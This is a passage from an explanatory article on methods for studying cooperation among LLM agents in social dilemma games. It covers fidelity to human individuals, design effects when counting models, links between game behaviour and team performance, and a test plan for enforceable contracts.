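Researchers can also predict just whether a change will raise or lower cooperation. In the human data that Gao and Raffo used, people cooperated 56.1 per cent of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5 per cent when their partners changed. Of the five language models, only Gemma clearly moved in the same direction, from 93 to 88 per cent. Microsoft's Phi moved in the opposite direction, from 28 to 50 per cent, even though its average over both conditions (39 per cent) was close to the human average (42 per cent). Gao and Raffo ran only 100 rounds per condition for each language model, so the exact figures are uncertain.

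### Check individuals as well as totals

A group of agents can also have the right average while its members behave unlike the people they are supposed to represent. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) used LLM agents to repeat a large human experiment in which each player had a position in a network and played the Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours. One network was a regular grid of 625 positions, and the other had 604 positions with 2 to 16 neighbours each.

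In the first tests on the grid, nine open-weight language models behaved very differently from one another. Most of the later work used a version of Llama 4, chosen because its cooperation was the closest of the nine to the human data. The resemblance to people is therefore a finding about that one model, and part of it comes from the selection.

Like the people, the Llama 4 agents cooperated less after the first rounds and then settled at a fairly steady level. The type of network also made little difference to either. Averages and spreads agreed less well:

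| | People: average | People: standard deviation | Llama 4: average | Llama 4: standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Grid** | 37% | 17 points | 29% | 7 points |
| **Irregular network** | 41% | 16 points | 31% | 15 points |
| **Grid, neighbours change each round** | 29% | 21 points | 24% | 5 points |
| **Irregular network, neighbours change each round** | 32% | 21 points | 36% | 9 points |

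The standard deviation measures how much individuals' cooperation rates differed. In three of the four conditions, the agents differed much less than the people did. Varying the language model's randomness setting did not change this on the grid, and another model, Qwen3, showed the same pattern.

The larger problem was how agents responded to their neighbours. After an agent on the grid had defected, the link between its neighbours' cooperation and its own next move was the reverse of that in people. Surrounding defectors with more cooperators would therefore have opposite effects on people and these agents. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues replaced a fifth of the agents with players that moved at random. This brought some results closer to the human data but did not correct how agents responded to their neighbours.

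The Barcelona experiment also shows why this weakens a claim about cause. Its researchers sorted the players into five types. Optimists, 20 per cent of the players, cooperate if mutual cooperation earns more than exploiting a cooperator. Pessimists, 21 per cent, cooperate if cooperating alone earns more than mutual defection. Envious players, 30 per cent, cooperate if a lone cooperator earns at least as much as the defector. Trustful players, 17 per cent, always cooperate, and the remaining 12 per cent choose at random.

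If a lone cooperator gets 4 points and a lone defector 11, only the trustful players and about half of the random ones cooperate, which is 23 per cent of the human players. A population of identical agents that each cooperate with a probability of 23 per cent would have the same average. If the lone cooperator's payoff rises to 6 points, it exceeds the 5 points for mutual defection, so the pessimists start to cooperate and the human rate rises to 44 per cent. The identical agents stay at 23 per cent because their choices don't depend on payoffs.

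Matching totals may therefore be enough for a forecast under unchanged conditions, but not for a claim about cause.

### Count language models as well as decisions

A large number of decisions can make a result look more general than it is. Suppose six language models make 8,586 decisions each, or 51,516 in all, about as many as in *CoopEval*. If the claim is about language models in general, the sample is six models, each measured many times.

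Let k be the number of language models, m the number of decisions by each, σ² the variance of a single decision, and ρ the correlation between two decisions by the same language model. The variance of one language model's average is

(1/m²) × [mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ²] = (σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The first term in the brackets on the left comes from the m separate decisions, and the second from the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of decisions. If the k language models are independent, averaging over them divides the variance by k. With km independent decisions, the variance would have been σ²/(km). The correlation therefore increases it by the factor 1 + (m − 1)ρ, which statisticians call the design effect, and the effective number of decisions is

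km / [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

With an illustrative ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 8,585 × 0.1, or 859.5. Dividing 51,516 by 859.5 gives about 60.

More decisions by the same six language models would hardly help. With 100 decisions each, the effective number would already be 55, and it can't exceed k/ρ, which is 60, however large m becomes. Twelve language models would raise that limit to 120. With the same ρ, the effective number is about 50 for both the 90,000 decisions in Huynh and colleagues' mixed games and the 200,000 in the scaling study, since each used five language models. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* is based on 826,990 decisions by 25 language models, so its effective number is at most 250.

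For a cooperation rate of 50 per cent, treating all 51,516 decisions as independent gives a margin of error of about 0.4 percentage points. With an effective sample size of 60, the margin is about 13 points. It widens to about 17 points after allowing for the fact that the variation between language models is estimated from only six of them.

A correlation (ρ) of 0.1 may be too low. If the average cooperation rate is 50 per cent, it implies a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points between language models. But in the shortest games that Payne and Alloui-Cros ran, one language model cooperated 2 per cent of the time and the other 96 per cent. If each language model never varied its choice, ρ would be 1 and the effective number would be six.

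The calculation applies to claims about the general level of cooperation. If a claim concerns only the six language models tested, each of their decisions counts as a separate observation, except to the extent that decisions within a game are correlated. A comparison between two conditions can also be more precise than an estimate of a single rate, because each language model serves as its own control. Its precision then depends on how much the effect differs between language models.

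### Compare games with realistic tasks

Most experiments on cooperation use games, but most people who deploy agents care about how they perform in real work. Few studies have measured the same language models in both settings. The clearest example is *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026), which found no earlier study that tested whether behaviour in games predicts performance in realistic shared tasks.

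Kumar and colleagues had 41 open-weight language models play six games and then work on scientific reports. Four teams of two or three agents worked in sequence under a shared budget, using data about subjects such as animal populations and medical tests. The researchers had made up the data, so they knew the correct answers. Models that put more effort into a coordination game wrote more accurate reports. Across the games, cooperative behaviour predicted the accuracy, quality and completeness of the reports, even after the researchers controlled for other factors such as general ability. The games were typically 67 times faster to run than the scientific tasks.

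This is encouraging for anyone who wants a quick test of teamwork, but it is weaker evidence about social dilemmas. In the coordination game, each player chooses an effort from 0 to 10 and earns twice the group's lowest effort, minus their own effort. If everyone chooses the same effort, nobody gains by choosing less. High effort therefore shows confidence that the others will also choose high effort, rather than willingness to give something up. The agents in the scientific task also shared a goal, since they were all working on the same report.

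Performance was much worse in the games with a stronger temptation. In the coordination game, 64 per cent of results came close to the best outcome for the group, compared with only 2.4 per cent in the public goods game. The 41 language models came from twelve families, so the effective number of independent cases is probably below 41.

Other researchers have made the games more realistic. In *Evaluating LLM Agents as Human Simulators in Climate Social Dilemmas*, language model agents acted as companies and investors in a climate-finance game that people also played. The agents cooperated in human-like ways, but their behaviour depended on how the situation was framed, and they often needed explicit help with the numbers. To test whether game results carry over to agents' work, researchers would have to give the same agents a task with a real conflict of interest, such as sharing a limited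 computing budget between projects for different clients. They could then check whether the agents that cooperated in the games also took less of the budget than they could have.

### A test plan for contracts

"Contracts raise cooperation among AI agents" is a useful claim to test because Tewolde and colleagues support it with both a theorem and a large measured effect. With its conditions included, the claim might read: "In social dilemmas played once, language model agents instructed to maximise their own points cooperate more when they can sign contracts that software enforces." This version assumes that the agents understand the contract, expect the software to collect the payments and cannot avoid them.

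Under the contract described earlier, each player who cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma receives 2 points from the other. With a payment of t points that the software collects with probability q, cooperating earns more whenever qt is above 1, provided that the agents know q. The experimenter can publish these predictions before running anything:

| Contract | Expected payment (qt) | Better action |
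|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0 | Defect |
| **Same text, but no payments** | 0 | Defect |
| **0.5 points, always collected** | 0.5 | Defect |
| **2 points, collected 40% of the time** | 0.8 | Defect |
| **2 points, collected 60% of the time** | 1.2 | Cooperate |
| **2 points, always collected** | 2 | Cooperate |

Without the middle rows, a rise in cooperation could come from the word "contract" or from the act of signing. To test designing a contract separately from keeping to one, the experimenter should have some agents write their own and give others a finished one. The experimenter should also present the same contract as prose and as a table, add games with three or more players, and quiz the agents about who pays whom.

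The experimenter should hold back some language models and games until the prompts are final. If contracts raise cooperation in all of 29 independently chosen models, the experimenter can be 95 per cent confident that contracts would fail to raise it in fewer than 10 per cent of the wider population of models, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. Several versions from one company would count for less because they are not independent. The final test should be a task without a payoff table, such as a shared queue in which agents can agree to pay for excess requests.

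For each language model, the experimenter should record how often it signs, how often it cooperates after signing, and what it and its partners earn. An average could otherwise hide a few agents that sign and then exploit a gap in the contract. The experimenter should also decide beforehand how small a rise would be too small to matter, perhaps 10 percentage points. These results would narrow the claim or defeat it:

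| Result | Consequence |
|---|---|
| **Cooperation rises only with finished contracts** | Narrows the claim to agents that don't have to design their own |
| **It rises only in two-player games** | Narrows the claim to pairs |
| **It rises only when the software always collects** | Narrows the claim to certain enforcement |
| **It rises with a table but not with prose** | Makes the result implementation-sensitive |
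| **Agents cooperate as listed but harm partners in unlisted ways** | Narrows the claim to the actions in the contract |
| **It rises as much without payments as with them** | Defeats the claim that payments are the cause |
| **It rises by less than 10 points in the new games and language models, although agents understand the contract and the software always collects** | Defeats the general claim |

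The last result counts as a defeat only if the experiment was large enough to detect a rise of 10 points. If the margin of error is 17 points, the verdict is "inconclusive".

Before recommending that marketplaces offer contracts, an experimenter would have to measure the costs of enforcement and the effects on buyers, as well as the rise in cooperation.
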